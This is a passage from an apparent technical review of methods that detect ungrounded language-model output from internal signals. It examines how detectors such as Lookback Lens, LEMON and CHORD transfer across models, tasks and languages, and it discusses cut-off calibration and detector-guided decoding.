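In *CHORD*, Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on one model's hidden states and tested it on another's. The AUROC was 0.47 to 0.52, no better than guessing, even when the two models' states had the same length. They also used each model's states to find the ten examples most similar to each of 5,000 question–answer pairs. The lists from two models shared only 3% to 11% of their entries. The labels in *CHORD* mostly concern whether an answer is correct, but the mismatch between hidden states should affect groundedness probes too.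 Rathmayr and colleagues expect their Grounding Probe to fail on a different observer for this reason, though they didn't test it.

### Lookback Lens with a map between heads

Chuang and colleagues dealt with the numbering problem by translating one model's heads into another's. They trained Lookback Lens on Llama-2-7B, which has 1,024 heads, and used it on Llama-2-13B, which has 1,600. The method has four steps:

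1. Llama-2-7B answers the training prompts.
2. Both models process these same answers, and the researchers record the average lookback ratio of every head for each example.
3. A linear regression learns to predict each of the smaller model's 1,024 ratios from all 1,600 of the larger model's.
4. For a new text, the regression converts the larger model's ratios, and the smaller model's classifier scores the result.

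For each head of the smaller model, the map is:

predicted ratio = constant + weight 1 × ratio of large head 1 + … + weight 1,600 × ratio of large head 1,600

If a head in the small model usually has a ratio halfway between those of two heads in the large one, the map can give each of those two heads a weight of 0.5. The map has about 1.6 million weights. Fitting it requires running both models on the same text, but it needs no groundedness labels for the larger model.

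The table gives the AUROC on Llama-2-13B for a detector trained on that model and for one transferred from Llama-2-7B.

| Training task → test task | Given spans: trained on 13B | Transferred from 7B | Windows: trained on 13B | Transferred from 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions → summaries | 0.840 | 0.735 | 0.604 | 0.588 |
| Summaries → questions | 0.843 | 0.782 | 0.608 | 0.605 |
| Questions → new questions | 0.933 | 0.806 | 0.637 | 0.624 |

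On given spans, the transferred detector loses 0.06 to 0.13 but remains far better than guessing. The largest of the three losses, 0.127, is in the last row, where the task stays the same. Chuang and colleagues say that transfer comes even closer to the original in that case, which is not true for given spans. On windows, the transferred detector loses almost nothing, but the detector trained on the 13B model is itself weak there, so there is little accuracy to lose.

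The experiment is an easy case in two respects. The two models belong to one family, with the same tokens and similar training. Llama-2-13B also seems to have processed the smaller model's answers, rather than its own, in both training and tests. If so, the results don't show whether the transferred detector would catch the larger model's own errors.

### LEMON: a detector that ignores the order of heads

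*LEMON* introduces a detector, also called LEMON, whose output doesn't depend on the order of the heads. Suppose a layer has two heads, with values of 0.8 and 0.3. A detector that multiplies the first head's value by 2 and the second's by −1, then adds the results, gives 2 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.3 = 1.3. If another model has the same heads in the opposite order, that detector gives 2 × 0.3 − 1 × 0.8 = −0.2.

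Now suppose the detector squares each value and takes the average. The result is (0.64 + 0.09) ÷ 2 = 0.365 in either order. It still depends on more than the average value, because two heads at 0.55 would give 0.303. LEMON works in this way, but with a small trained network in place of the squaring. The version that performed best on ungrounded text has five steps:

1. It turns attention into a graph, as CHARM does, but merges the whole prompt into one node and groups the answer into windows of eight tokens. It ignores attention weights below 0.1.
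2. Each link holds a grid of attention values, with one cell for each head in each layer. Each window also gets the average probability that the model gave to its tokens.
3. In one or two rounds of message passing, the same small network updates every cell of the grid.
4. A small transformer then combines each window with earlier ones, separately for each cell.
5. The detector averages over all the cells and turns the result into a score for the window.

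LEMON averages over cells, so the same detector can handle a model with 28 layers of 28 heads and one with 40 layers of 40. But unlike Lookback Lens, it can't learn that a particular head is especially reliable. It also ignores layer numbers, which the paper describes as a modelling choice. This is harder to justify than ignoring the order of heads within a layer, which doesn't affect the model. The order of layers does, because each layer works on the output of the one before.

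LEMON is fast enough to run while a model generates text. On Llama-2-13B, this added about 6% to the generation time, mostly for extracting the attention weights and updating the graph. A later section covers using LEMON to stop an answer early.

### Results on models left out of training

The main test uses six models from three families. Each detector was trained on five of the models and tested on the sixth, using RAGTruth's three tasks. Hidden states and lookback ratios were classified with logistic regression, with the inputs padded with zeros where models differ in size. "Aligned lookback" first matches layers by relative depth, then pairs the heads whose average ratios are most alike. It calculates the new model's averages from only the answer being tested. Token probability needs no training. The values are AUROC, averaged over the tasks.

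| Model left out | Lookback ratio | Hidden states | CHARM | Aligned lookback | Token probability | LEMON |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.488 | 0.529 | 0.455 | 0.613 | 0.578 | 0.749 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.539 | 0.525 | 0.573 | 0.542 | 0.523 | 0.755 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.495 | 0.510 | 0.422 | 0.575 | 0.676 | 0.685 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.524 | 0.503 | 0.442 | 0.606 | 0.583 | 0.648 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.543 | 0.493 | 0.419 | 0.501 | 0.616 | 0.662 |
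| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.500 | 0.522 | 0.578 | 0.587 | 0.611 | 0.663 |
| Average | 0.515 | 0.514 | 0.481 | 0.571 | 0.598 | 0.694 |

Without some way to match heads or states between models, the trained detectors are no better than guessing on another model. This includes CHARM, which slightly outperformed Lookback Lens when both were trained and tested on the same model. LEMON has the highest average for every model. Each model and task is scored separately, which avoids the inflation seen in pooled RAGTruth scores.

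LEMON's advantage over token probability, however, is 0.17 and 0.23 on the two Llama-2 models but only 0.01 to 0.07 on the other four. LEMON also averages 0.76 on question answering but only 0.66 on summaries and Yelp descriptions.

Token probability is a weak baseline here because it doesn't learn from labels, as the other detectors do. *LEMON* also tests a small transformer trained on token probabilities alone, which reached 0.645. Adding attention improves on that score by about 0.05, half of the 0.10 gain that the main comparison suggests. LEMON without token probabilities reached 0.656.

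The evidence for the order-free design itself is better. Replacing it with ordinary networks that treat each position differently lowered the average to 0.587.

For every model held out in this test, the training data included a related model, such as Llama-2-13B for Llama-2-7B. But LEMON doesn't seem to need a wide range of training models. When trained on one model and tested on the other five, it still averaged 0.669.

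### Labels from a language model

Only the two Llama-2 models and Mistral-7B have RAGTruth's human labels. Qwen2.5-32B labeled the outputs of the other three, and it tends to flag too much. In one Yelp description, it flagged free Wi-Fi and outdoor seating even though the record listed both.

The problem seems serious for question answering. Qwen2.5-32B flagged at least one ungrounded span in 28 of the 30 answers that the researchers checked, whereas human annotators found such spans in 29% of RAGTruth's answers to questions. Both figures can be right only if the newer models are far worse than those of 2023. The answers were also cut off at 256 tokens, which left many incomplete.

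LEMON's scores on Mistral-Nemo and the two Qwen models therefore partly measure agreement with a labeller that flags too much, which may help explain why they are lower than its scores on the Llama-2 models. The same labels made up part of the training data in every test.

### Transfer to questions without documents

*LEMON* also tests the trained detectors on ten further models that answered questions from memory. The detectors' average AUROC was 0.677, compared with 0.538 for token probability, though token probability did better on one model, Phi-4-mini. Most of the test sets have 100 answers or fewer, so the results for individual models are imprecise.

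The researchers take this as evidence that LEMON transfers well. But LEMON works almost as well without a passage as with one, so it probably responds partly to general signs of error, as Lookback Lens seems to.

### Reconciling the two results for the lookback ratio

Chuang and colleagues report up to 0.806 for a transferred Lookback Lens, while *LEMON* reports 0.515 without alignment and 0.571 with it. Much of the gap arises because the 0.806 is for given spans, whereas LEMON and its baselines score windows of eight tokens. On windows of that length, the Lookback Lens of Chuang and colleagues scored 0.588 to 0.624 after transfer, not far from the 0.613 and 0.542 that aligned lookback reached on the two Llama-2 models.

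The rest of the difference could come from how each study matched the heads. Chuang and colleagues fitted a detailed map on text that both models had processed, and never applied the classifier to the larger model's raw ratios. *LEMON* aligns heads using only the averages from a single answer, and its alignment has to work across three model families. Both studies are consistent with different models having similar signals at different heads.

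*LEMON* doesn't test the linear map of Chuang and colleagues, which would be a stronger baseline. A developer could fit such a map for any new open model by running the model on old answers. If those answers are already labeled, the developer could also train a new detector on that model's internals, because the labels describe the text and not the model that processed it. Rathmayr and colleagues set up each of their observers this way.

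A model's internals may look different when it writes its own errors than when it reads another model's. CH-Wang and colleagues found that probes trained on natural errors failed badly on edited summaries the model had not written.

A few labelled answers from the new model may also be enough to train a detector. With ten labelled answers, a classifier on LEMON's features had an AUROC 0.022 higher than a Lookback Lens trained on the same ten. With more labels, the two performed about equally well, so LEMON is most useful when there are almost no labels for the new model.

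### Use relations between hidden states

Deng and colleagues look for a similar solution for hidden states. If one model's states are a rotated version of another's, the individual numbers differ, but the distances between states are the same. For example, rotating the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) by 90 degrees gives (0, 1) and (−1, 0), which are the same distance apart.

In a simple version, Deng and colleagues calculate the distance between the states of each pair of tokens, give less weight to pairs that are far apart in the text, and use the results as weights for averaging the states. A classifier trained on these averages scored 0.62 to 0.67 on other models, compared with 0.47 to 0.52 for raw states. However, perplexity, a measure based on token probabilities, scored about 0.63 without training, and semantic entropy scored about 0.75.

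The full detector, CHORD, learns which relations matter among layers, tokens and blocks of numbers within a state. During training, it repeatedly treats one of the source models as new, which favours signals that transfer to other models. Deng and colleagues report that it outperforms other detectors on model families left out of training. Most of their tests concern factual questions, mathematics or code, so it is uncertain whether CHORD would help detect ungrounded text.

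### Keep the observer and change the generator

When an observer model scores the answers, the detector always gets its signals from that model, and only the text changes between generators. *LUMINA* tests this setup by using six models to score RAGTruth answers from seven generators, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B gave stable results across generators. Two newer models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 4 Scout, also performed well.

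LUMINA learns no coefficients, so a company can also change the observer without training anything. But the new observer's scores may fall in a different range, so the company would still have to choose a new cut-off.

When LUMINA uses an observer, its context score measures how much the documents change the observer's predictions, which is not direct evidence of whether the generator relied on those documents. The detector still works, so its success can't depend entirely on measuring the generator's behaviour.

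*InterpDetect* uses a much smaller observer, Qwen3-0.6B. Its classifier was trained on 7,799 labelled spans, most of them sentences, from Qwen3-0.6B's own answers to financial questions. Its F1 was about 75% both on new answers by the same model and on answers by GPT-4.1 mini. The precision and recall of the various detectors imply that at most half of GPT-4.1 mini's answers were ungrounded. Flagging every answer would therefore have given an F1 of at most 67%, so the classifier transferred at least partly to the new generator.

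ReDeEP's method of choosing heads did not carry over to the new observer, Qwen3-0.6B. Sun and colleagues found a link between heads' copying scores and their external context scores in Llama-2-7B, but *InterpDetect* finds none in Qwen3-0.6B. It therefore starts with scores from all 448 heads and 28 FFNs and removes redundant scores, leaving 341. Copying scores may be a poor guide to which heads are useful in models other than those Sun and colleagues studied.

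### Does the observer's size matter?

*Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (May 2026) compares seven observer models from four families, each with its own classifier trained on labelled answers.

| Observer | Parameters | AUROC on RAGTruth | Balanced accuracy on LLM-AggreFact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 0.825 | 67.8% |
| Pythia | 1.4 billion | 0.819 | 68.7% |
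| Gemma-2 | 2 billion | 0.814 | 67.8% |
| Llama-3 | 3 billion | 0.824 | 67.1% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 0.835 | 69.0% |
| Llama-3 | 8 billion | 0.819 | 68.6% |
| Gemma-2 | 9 billion | 0.837 | 69.9% |

The paper concludes that model family matters more than size, but its results don't show this. It cites as evidence that the smallest Qwen model beat several larger models from other families on RAGTruth, and that the 3-billion-parameter Llama beat the 8-billion one. The two Llama models differ by 0.005 in AUROC. With about 2,260 test answers, the standard error of each AUROC is about 0.01, so chance could explain the difference. The Gemma family has both the lowest and the highest AUROC in the table, and the larger model is better in both the Gemma and Qwen families.

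They do show that a small observer can come close to a large one in this set-up. But some of the similarity arises because every classifier also receives three inputs that don't depend on the observer: HHEM's score, the relative length of the answer and its word overlap with the source.

The paper also reports similar accuracy for each of RAGTruth's six generators. However, the processed data didn't record which model wrote each answer, so the researchers divided the answers into artificial groups of 377. The similar accuracy is therefore not evidence that the detector works equally well on all six generators.

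A detector's size seems to matter more when there are no documents. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) tests detectors on Qwen3 models with 0.6, 8 and 32 billion parameters and on Gemma 3 12B, using answers to TriviaQA questions. Smaller detectors generally transferred worse to stronger generators, and a detector's size appeared to matter more than whether it used the same model that generated the answer. Obeso and colleagues also found that probes on larger models did consistently better. They suggest that a small model may lack the knowledge needed to confirm a larger model's output.

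This could explain why the studies differ, since an observer needs less stored knowledge when a passage supplies the facts.

### Models that remain untested

Outsiders can't examine the internals of the leading closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, and none of these studies applies a detector to them. An observer can read the answers of such models, but the newest closed generator in these tests is GPT-4.1 mini. Testing an observer on a current closed model would require a new set of labelled answers. If the model makes few errors, annotators would have to read many answers to find enough ungrounded ones.

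The largest open models of 2026 are also missing from these tests. LEMON covers models with 135 million to 13 billion parameters, released between 2023 and 2025. Deng and colleagues test larger models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, but mostly on questions that have no supporting passage.

Computing requirements are one obstacle. LEMON's experiments all ran on a single graphics card. The weights of a model with 70 billion parameters usually take up about 140 GB, more than such a card can hold. LEMON also cannot use the faster standard attention software.

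## Does a detector carry over to another task or subject?

A company that keeps the same model may still give it new work. A detector trained on answers to web searches might next have to check summaries of insurance contracts. Researchers call success in such cases "transfer" or "generalization", but these words cover several different changes:

- The task changes, for example from answering questions to writing summaries.
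- The subject or the language changes, for example from bridges to medicine.
- The errors change. A system that used to add details such as "free of charge" may now misstate figures.
- The labelling rule changes. RAGTruth counts a true but unsupported statement as an error, while a dataset that labels correctness doesn't.
- The share of ungrounded answers changes.

A new dataset usually brings several of these changes at once, which makes it hard to tell why a detector's accuracy fell.

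### Lookback Lens on questions and summaries

Chuang and colleagues trained Lookback Lens on answers to questions and tested it on news summaries, then did the reverse. They did the same with a classifier that uses the hidden states of layer 28. The table compares the AUROC of each transferred detector with that of a detector trained on the test task.

| Detector | Test task | Given spans: trained on same task | Trained on other task | Windows: trained on same task | Trained on other task |
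|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback Lens | Summaries | 0.888 | 0.853 | 0.853 | 0.661 |
| Lookback Lens | Questions | 0.912 | 0.820 | 0.871 | 0.660 |
| Hidden states | Summaries | 0.833 | 0.836 | 0.952 | 0.577 |
| Hidden states | Questions | 0.914 | 0.847 | 0.973 | 0.588 |

On given spans, Lookback Lens transfers slightly better to summaries and the hidden-state classifier slightly better to questions. Chuang and colleagues write that Lookback Lens consistently does better on new tasks, but this is true only for windows.

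Detection is harder on windows, which match real use, partly because the grounded words in a mixed window dilute the signal. Windows are also much shorter than a typical grounded span, so random variation between tokens averages out less.

Suppose a detector's token scores average 0.6 for ungrounded tokens and 0.4 for grounded ones, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and vary independently. If the ungrounded span "free of charge" is given in advance, its expected mean score is 0.6, and the AUROC for separating spans like it from grounded spans of 100 tokens is 0.96. If the detector scores eight-word windows instead, a window with "free" and seven grounded words has an expected mean score of 0.425, compared with 0.4 for a fully grounded window, and the AUROC is 0.60. With two or three ungrounded words in the window, the AUROC rises to 0.69 or 0.77.

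The random split likely inflated the same-task window scores, which would explain why a new task lowers scores so much more on windows than on given spans. Dilution doesn't explain this difference. With new datasets, Matys and colleagues got 0.752 on questions and 0.700 on summaries. Compared with those scores, changing the task lowers performance by about 0.09 and 0.04 respectively, not 0.2.

### The HalluRAG study

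Ridder and Schilling built HalluRAG to train classifiers that would work for any RAG system. Its questions are about facts newer than the models' training data. To vary the prompts, they used three templates, three passage lengths, and one, three or five passages per prompt.

They recorded the hidden state and the FFN's intermediate activations at the last token of each generated sentence, in both the middle and last layers. The activations show how strongly the state matched each key. They trained small neural networks on each kind of signal, using balanced data so that guessing would be right half the time. The table gives the range of average accuracy across the four signals.

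| Training and test data | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| HalluRAG for both | 60–66% | 67–75% |
| Trained on HalluRAG, tested on RAGTruth | 50–53% | 55–57% |
| Trained on RAGTruth, tested on HalluRAG | 50–55% | 58–64% |
| HalluRAG, answerable questions only | 75–78% | 69–71% |
| HalluRAG, unanswerable questions only | 82–87% | Almost 100% |

On the other dataset, the Llama-2-7B classifiers performed close to chance, and the Mistral classifiers kept only part of their accuracy. The Llama-2-13B classifiers were about 50% accurate even on HalluRAG.

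The last two rows suggest one reason for the poor transfer. If a question is unanswerable, the grounded response is to say so, and a classifier only has to recognise whether the model declined. That helps little with RAGTruth's summaries and Yelp descriptions, where the model has no reason to decline. Classifiers trained only on answerable questions also did no better than guessing on the full HalluRAG test set, so transfer can fail even within one dataset.

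Ridder and Schilling blame the dataset's size (1,080 prompts per model configuration) and lack of variety. The questions GPT-4o wrote also stay close to the wording of the passages, unlike real users' questions. Leaving one template or passage length out of training made no significant difference, but this was an easy test because the test set still included templates and lengths seen in training.

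Detectors trained on this kind of data can transfer well. RAGognizer, trained on similarly designed data, did well on RAGTruth's question answering. The detector in *LUMINA*, which needs no trained classifier, also did well on RAGTruth and on HalluRAG's answerable questions.

### Transfer that works in only one direction

Xiong and colleagues trained RAGLens on each of RAGTruth's three tasks and tested it on all three. These are the AUROC values with Llama-2-7B's hidden states:

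| Trained on | Tested on news summaries | Question answering | Yelp descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.819 | 0.825 | 0.644 |
| Question answering | 0.708 | 0.884 | 0.661 |
| Yelp descriptions | 0.539 | 0.662 | 0.845 |

A detector trained on summaries works well on questions, but one trained on questions works less well on summaries. A detector trained on Yelp descriptions is almost useless on summaries. All three tasks come from the same dataset and annotation project, so differences between the tasks probably explain most of these losses.

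Transfer between datasets is even more uneven. A detector trained on RAGTruth scored 0.802 on AggreFact, a collection of summaries, but one trained on AggreFact scored only 0.533 on RAGTruth. With Llama-2-13B, the score from AggreFact to RAGTruth was 0.467, worse than guessing. RAGTruth covers three tasks and AggreFact only one, so Xiong and colleagues conclude that training on several tasks helps.

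That can't be the full explanation. TofuEval also covers a single task, dialogue summarization, yet a detector trained on it scored 0.775 on RAGTruth, nearly as high as its 0.785 on TofuEval itself. However, pooling RAGTruth's tasks may have inflated the 0.775. Separate results for each task would show whether it did.

### New kinds of error and new labelling rules

A detector's accuracy can depend on the kind of error even when the task stays the same. CH-Wang and colleagues found that probes trained on edited errors did badly on natural ones, and the Grounding Probe of Rathmayr and colleagues lost accuracy on HaluEval's artificial summary errors. Contradictions and unsupported additions may also differ in how hard they are to detect. On TRIVIA+, Chen and colleagues found that a method that compares several sampled answers caught 87% of contradictions but 59% of additions. The difference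 was not statistically significant for the other five methods they tested, none of which uses the generator's internals.

Changing how the data is labelled can make the same detector look much better or worse. In that study, a model judge with a few worked examples in its prompt had an F1 of 0.69 against human labels but 0.93 against labels from a prompted language model. Agreement with another language model is therefore a poor substitute for accuracy.

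A larger change is to label whether an answer is correct instead of whether it is grounded. Liu, Tang and Tung (2026), in *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models*, tested detectors with correctness labels on Qwen3.5-9B. They trained on 30,000 multi-hop questions, which require facts from several passages, and tested on three other datasets of simpler questions. The model received each dataset's supporting passages, and a larger Qwen model judged its answers. Their own detector, BEATRICE, combines hidden states, attention, token probabilities and the contributions of each layer.

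| Detector | Multi-hop questions | PopQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEATRICE | 0.932 | 0.948 | 0.896 | 0.930 |
| SAPLMA | 0.892 | 0.924 | 0.847 | 0.883 |
| Lookback Lens | 0.851 | 0.906 | 0.777 | 0.814 |
| ReDeEP, parametric knowledge only | 0.664 | 0.732 | 0.666 | 0.715 |
| LUMINA | 0.596 | 0.703 | 0.629 | 0.617 |

The three trained detectors transfer well here. The training set is far larger than HalluRAG's, and the kind of answer and the labelling method stay the same. Text-only classifiers trained on the same data scored within a few points of BEATRICE on multi-hop questions, but their scores fell sharply on the hardest of the new datasets. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to surface patterns in the text that don't transfer.

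LUMINA and the ReDeEP score do much worse than the trained detectors, even on multi-hop questions. Both target groundedness rather than correctness, which may partly explain the gap, although correct answers should usually be grounded when the passages contain the right answer. The gap may also arise because the model already knew many of the facts. It answered 71% of the TriviaQA questions correctly without a passage, and a passage that only confirms what a model knows may hardly change its predictions.

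### Medicine, law and finance

Most tests on specialist subjects measure whether answers are correct, not whether documents support them. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) reports the broadest one, which trained classifiers on general knowledge, law, finance, science, moral judgment and software security, using five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The classifiers' inputs measure the contribution of each FFN neuron, meaning one key–value pair. Averaged over the models, AUROC was 0.783 on the training subject and 0.563 on a different one.

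Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that errors on different subjects involve different neurons, but their datasets differ in task as well as subject. The finance task is to classify the sentiment of a sentence, the law task is to identify the holding of a case, and the software task is to decide whether code is vulnerable. They also trained classifiers to select neurons from hundreds of thousands of candidates (about 459,000 in Llama-3.1-8B) using only 1,000 questions per subject. Retraining with another random seed often selected different neurons, with an average overlap of 0.47, where 1 means identical sets. Some of the difference between subjects may therefore be noise.

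The loss can be smaller when the new task is closer to the training task. *ICR Probe* (2025) trained detectors on one dataset, tested them on another, and reported average AUROC drops of 8.6% for its own method, 10.2% for SAPLMA and 11.7% for SEP.

*When Answers Stray from Questions* (2026) trained detectors on three general question-answering datasets and tested them on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, with four models. Its detector splits an answer's representation into a part that aligns with the question and a part orthogonal to it. A version that uses the orthogonal part had the highest AUROC on BioASQ, and its AUROC fell the least compared with training on BioASQ itself. For groundedness, TRIVIA+ has 139 human-labelled answers about COVID-19, but Chen and colleagues don't report the detectors' results on them separately. Only about 20 of these answers are ungrounded, which is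 too few for a precise test.

At least one paper, *InterpDetect*, tests groundedness detection in finance. It trained and tested its detector on questions about company reports, so it shows that ReDeEP's scores can be useful there, but not that a detector trained elsewhere would work. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) uses probes to look for wrong numerical answers, especially confident ones, in two financial datasets, FinQA and TAT-QA. This is a different problem from finding unsupported claims, because a wrong total can come from figures that are all in the source.

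No published study seems to use legal documents to test detectors that find ungrounded text from a model's internal signals. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) introduces a benchmark of individual claims based on recent appellate cases and describes the evaluation of detectors in legal RAG as particularly underexplored.

### Other languages

Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, tested three detectors on four models. The models answered far fewer questions correctly in languages with little training data, such as Bengali, than in English. The drop in the detectors' accuracy was often several times smaller. The detectors worked well when trained and tested in the same language, or when trained on several languages together, but not when trained in only one language and tested in another.

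*MultiHaluDet* (2026) reports more positive results, with its hidden-state detector generalizing across languages that have much, moderate and little training data. But its test data are machine translations of English datasets, so the questions and subjects stay the same. Questions originally written in Bengali could differ more. *CrossHallu* (2026) uses six models to test transfer between English and Arabic, between Arabic datasets, and across language and dataset at once.

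All three studies concern errors in question answering. None provides good evidence about a common RAG problem, keeping an answer faithful to documents written in another language.

### Long documents and several steps of reasoning

Every detector that Chen and colleagues compared by length on TRIVIA+ scored lower on long documents. For contexts under 1,000 characters, F1 was 0.725 for a fine-tuned Mistral-7B and 0.712 for a model judge. Above 5,000 characters, it was 0.504 and 0.621. Part of the drop occurs because only 28% of the long-context answers were ungrounded, compared with 40% of the short-context ones, which lowers F1 even for a detector that works equally well at both lengths. Flagging every answer as ungrounded would have scored 0.57 on the short contexts and 0.44 on the long ones. That drop of 0.13 is larger than the judge's drop of 0.09 but smaller than the fine-tuned model's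 drop of 0.22.

The main evidence on whether internal signals carry over is ReDeEP's AUROC of about 0.60 on TRIVIA+. Other models wrote those answers, but that explains only part of the weak result, because ReDeEP still scored 0.737 with Llama-2-7B and 0.727 with Llama-2-13B when Chen and colleagues ran it on RAGTruth answers from all six generators.

There is even less evidence on multi-step reasoning. Liu and colleagues tested transfer from multi-hop questions to simple ones, but not the reverse. They point out that a model can reach the correct final answer after getting an intermediate step wrong. They would label such an answer correct, although the sources may contradict part of the reasoning.

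### Why a cut-off fails on new data

A detector can rank answers equally well on two datasets and still need a different cut-off on each. Suppose a detector with an AUROC of about 0.93 catches 80% of ungrounded answers and wrongly flags 10% of grounded ones. The table shows the results for 1,000 answers.

| | 35% ungrounded | 10% ungrounded | 10% ungrounded, higher cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ungrounded answers flagged | 280 of 350 | 80 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
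| Grounded answers flagged | 65 of 650 | 90 of 900 | 18 of 900 |
| Precision | 81% | 47% | 74% |
| Recall | 80% | 80% | 50% |

A higher cut-off restores most of the precision lost when ungrounded answers become rarer, but the detector then misses half of the errors.

The share of ungrounded answers often varies between datasets and prompts. In TRIVIA+, it ranges from 14% for COVID-19 questions to 50% for DROP, a dataset that requires reasoning over paragraphs. In HalluRAG, Llama-2-7B's share was about 16% with one prompt template and 32–40% with another. Mistral-7B's natural share was about 10%, so a classifier that was right 75% of the time on each class would have a precision of only 25% on that model's answers.

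A detector's scores can also shift between datasets. Suppose two ungrounded answers score 0.7 and 0.6, and two grounded ones score 0.4 and 0.3. A cut-off of 0.5 separates them. If every score is 0.25 lower on a new dataset, the ungrounded answers still rank above the grounded ones, but the same cut-off misses both of them.

This problem may not show up in published F1 scores. Chen and colleagues chose each cut-off on the test data because the share of ungrounded answers differed between their validation and test sets. They acknowledge that this may inflate F1. A company can't choose a cut-off this way using answers it hasn't labelled.

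Choosing a new cut-off takes fewer labels than training a new detector, but it still takes many when errors are rare. If 10% of answers are ungrounded, a random sample of 100 contains only about ten of them, so an estimated recall of 80% has a standard error of 13 percentage points. Precision is easier to check because annotators only need to read flagged answers. With 100 flagged answers, the standard error is at most 5 points.

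## Can a detector improve what the model writes?

A detector can flag an ungrounded answer for readers, but it doesn't give them a better one. Some researchers therefore use detectors while the model is writing, to choose between possible continuations, adjust the model's computation, or stop the answer before an error. Others use a detector's score as a reward in training. In all these uses, the detector's mistakes affect what the model writes.

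### Lookback Lens guided decoding

Chuang and colleagues used Lookback Lens to guide Llama-2-7B as it wrote. Their method repeats three steps:

1. The model samples eight continuations of the text so far, each eight tokens long.
2. Lookback Lens estimates the probability that each continuation is grounded.
3. The system adds the continuation with the highest probability to the answer and discards the other seven.

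The process stops when the model ends its answer or reaches a length limit. If the answer so far is "The bridge opened in May 1998", one continuation might be "Pedestrians and cyclists can use it to cross" and another "Pedestrians and cyclists can use it for free". The classifier should score the first one higher because it makes no claim about fees.

Lookback Lens can't choose single tokens in this way, because the attention at each step is the same whichever token the model picks. Different continuations of several tokens produce different attention patterns, which the classifier can compare.

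### Results with Llama-2-7B

Chuang and colleagues trained the classifier only on CNN/DM news summaries, then tested it on three other datasets. For XSum, GPT-4o judged whether each of 1,000 summaries was grounded. For Natural Questions, a response passed if it contained a reference answer. For 50 conversations, GPT-4o rated from 1 to 10 how faithful the model's second reply was to the earlier messages. The table compares greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, with several other ways of choosing the continuation.

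| Method | XSum: grounded | Natural Questions: correct | Conversations: faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 49.0% | 71.2% | 6.08 |
| Lookback Lens | 58.6% | 74.2% | 6.27 |
| Vectara's entailment model | 59.0% | 74.2% | 6.12 |
| Small entailment model | 44.1% | 72.5% | 5.72 |
| Hidden states, layer 28 | 48.9% | 73.0% | 5.71 |

Lookback Lens reduced the number of ungrounded XSum summaries from 510 to 414, or by 19%. A newer model that makes fewer errors would have less to gain.

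Vectara's entailment model, which takes only the text as input, did about as well as Lookback Lens, but it was trained on far more data. With continuations of 16 tokens, which are closer to complete statements, the entailment model reached 62.1% on XSum and Lookback Lens reached 57.7%.

The experiment lacks one important control, a random choice among the eight continuations. On XSum, the hidden-state classifier's choices were no better than greedy decoding, which suggests that sampling alone doesn't help there. On Natural Questions, however, every method beat greedy decoding by 1.3 to 3.0 points, including those that failed on XSum, so part of that gain may come from sampling rather than the detectors.

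The gains were smaller when Chuang and colleagues transferred the detector to Llama-2-13B. The share of XSum summaries that were grounded rose 3.2 points from 52.9%, compared with 6.7 points for Vectara's model. When both the model and the task changed, they found no significant improvement.

### Why a good detector can choose badly

The hidden-state classifiers didn't improve the XSum summaries, and Chuang and colleagues suggest this is because XSum differs too much from the training data. The classifiers had scored high on windows from their own task, but the random split probably inflated those scores.

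Another possible reason is that AUROC compares text from many prompts, whereas guided decoding compares continuations of the same text. Suppose an easy prompt has seven grounded continuations out of eight, and a hard prompt has one out of eight. A detector gives every continuation of the easy prompt a groundedness score of 0.9 and every continuation of the hard prompt 0.2. Its AUROC over the 16 continuations is 0.875, but because all continuations of the same prompt get the same score, using the scores to choose among them is no better than choosing at random.

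Researchers could test for this by labelling several continuations of each prompt and calculating AUROC within each prompt. Hidden states may still help with selecting responses. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) describes SWIFT, which uses hidden states to score several sampled responses and keep the best.

### The limits of sampling

A detector can only choose a grounded continuation if the model samples one. If each continuation is grounded with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of eight independent samples is grounded is:

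1 − (1 − *p*)⁸

This is the success rate of a perfect detector. The last column of the next table gives the success rate of an imperfect detector, which accepts 90% of grounded continuations and 10% of ungrounded ones, then picks at random among those it accepts. If it accepts none, it picks at random from all eight.

| Chance that one continuation is grounded | At least one of eight is grounded | Imperfect detector picks a grounded one |
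|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | Over 0.99 | 0.93 |
| 0.20 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.23 |

Guided decoding therefore helps least where the model is most likely to err. If only 5% of continuations are grounded, the system needs 35 samples for the same 0.83 chance that at least one is grounded. More samples help less with the imperfect detector. When 20% of continuations are grounded, only 69% of those it accepts are grounded, so its success rate can't rise above 0.69 however many continuations the system samples.

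Errors also build up over an answer. A 32-token summary takes four steps, so if the system picks a grounded continuation 90% of the time, independently at each step, the whole summary is grounded only 66% of the time. The method never replaces an earlier choice. A continuation that contains no error can also make a later one hard to avoid. For example, if it ends with "Using the bridge costs", the model cannot finish the sentence with anything grounded in the passage.

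The method generates eight times as many tokens as it keeps. A 256-token answer requires 32 steps and 2,048 generated tokens. The eight continuations can run in parallel, but Chuang and colleagues still needed 20–30 seconds per example with the 7B model and 40–60 seconds with the 13B model. At that speed, the 1,000 XSum summaries would take about 5.5 to 8.5 hours on the 7B model. The researchers call the method preliminary and suggest that changing the attention directly might be faster.

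### Change the prediction at each step

Other methods change the model's prediction for each token, so they don't need to sample several continuations. Context-aware decoding runs the model with and without the passage and favours tokens that the passage makes more likely. In a simple version:

new score = probability with the passage × (probability with the passage ÷ probability without it)

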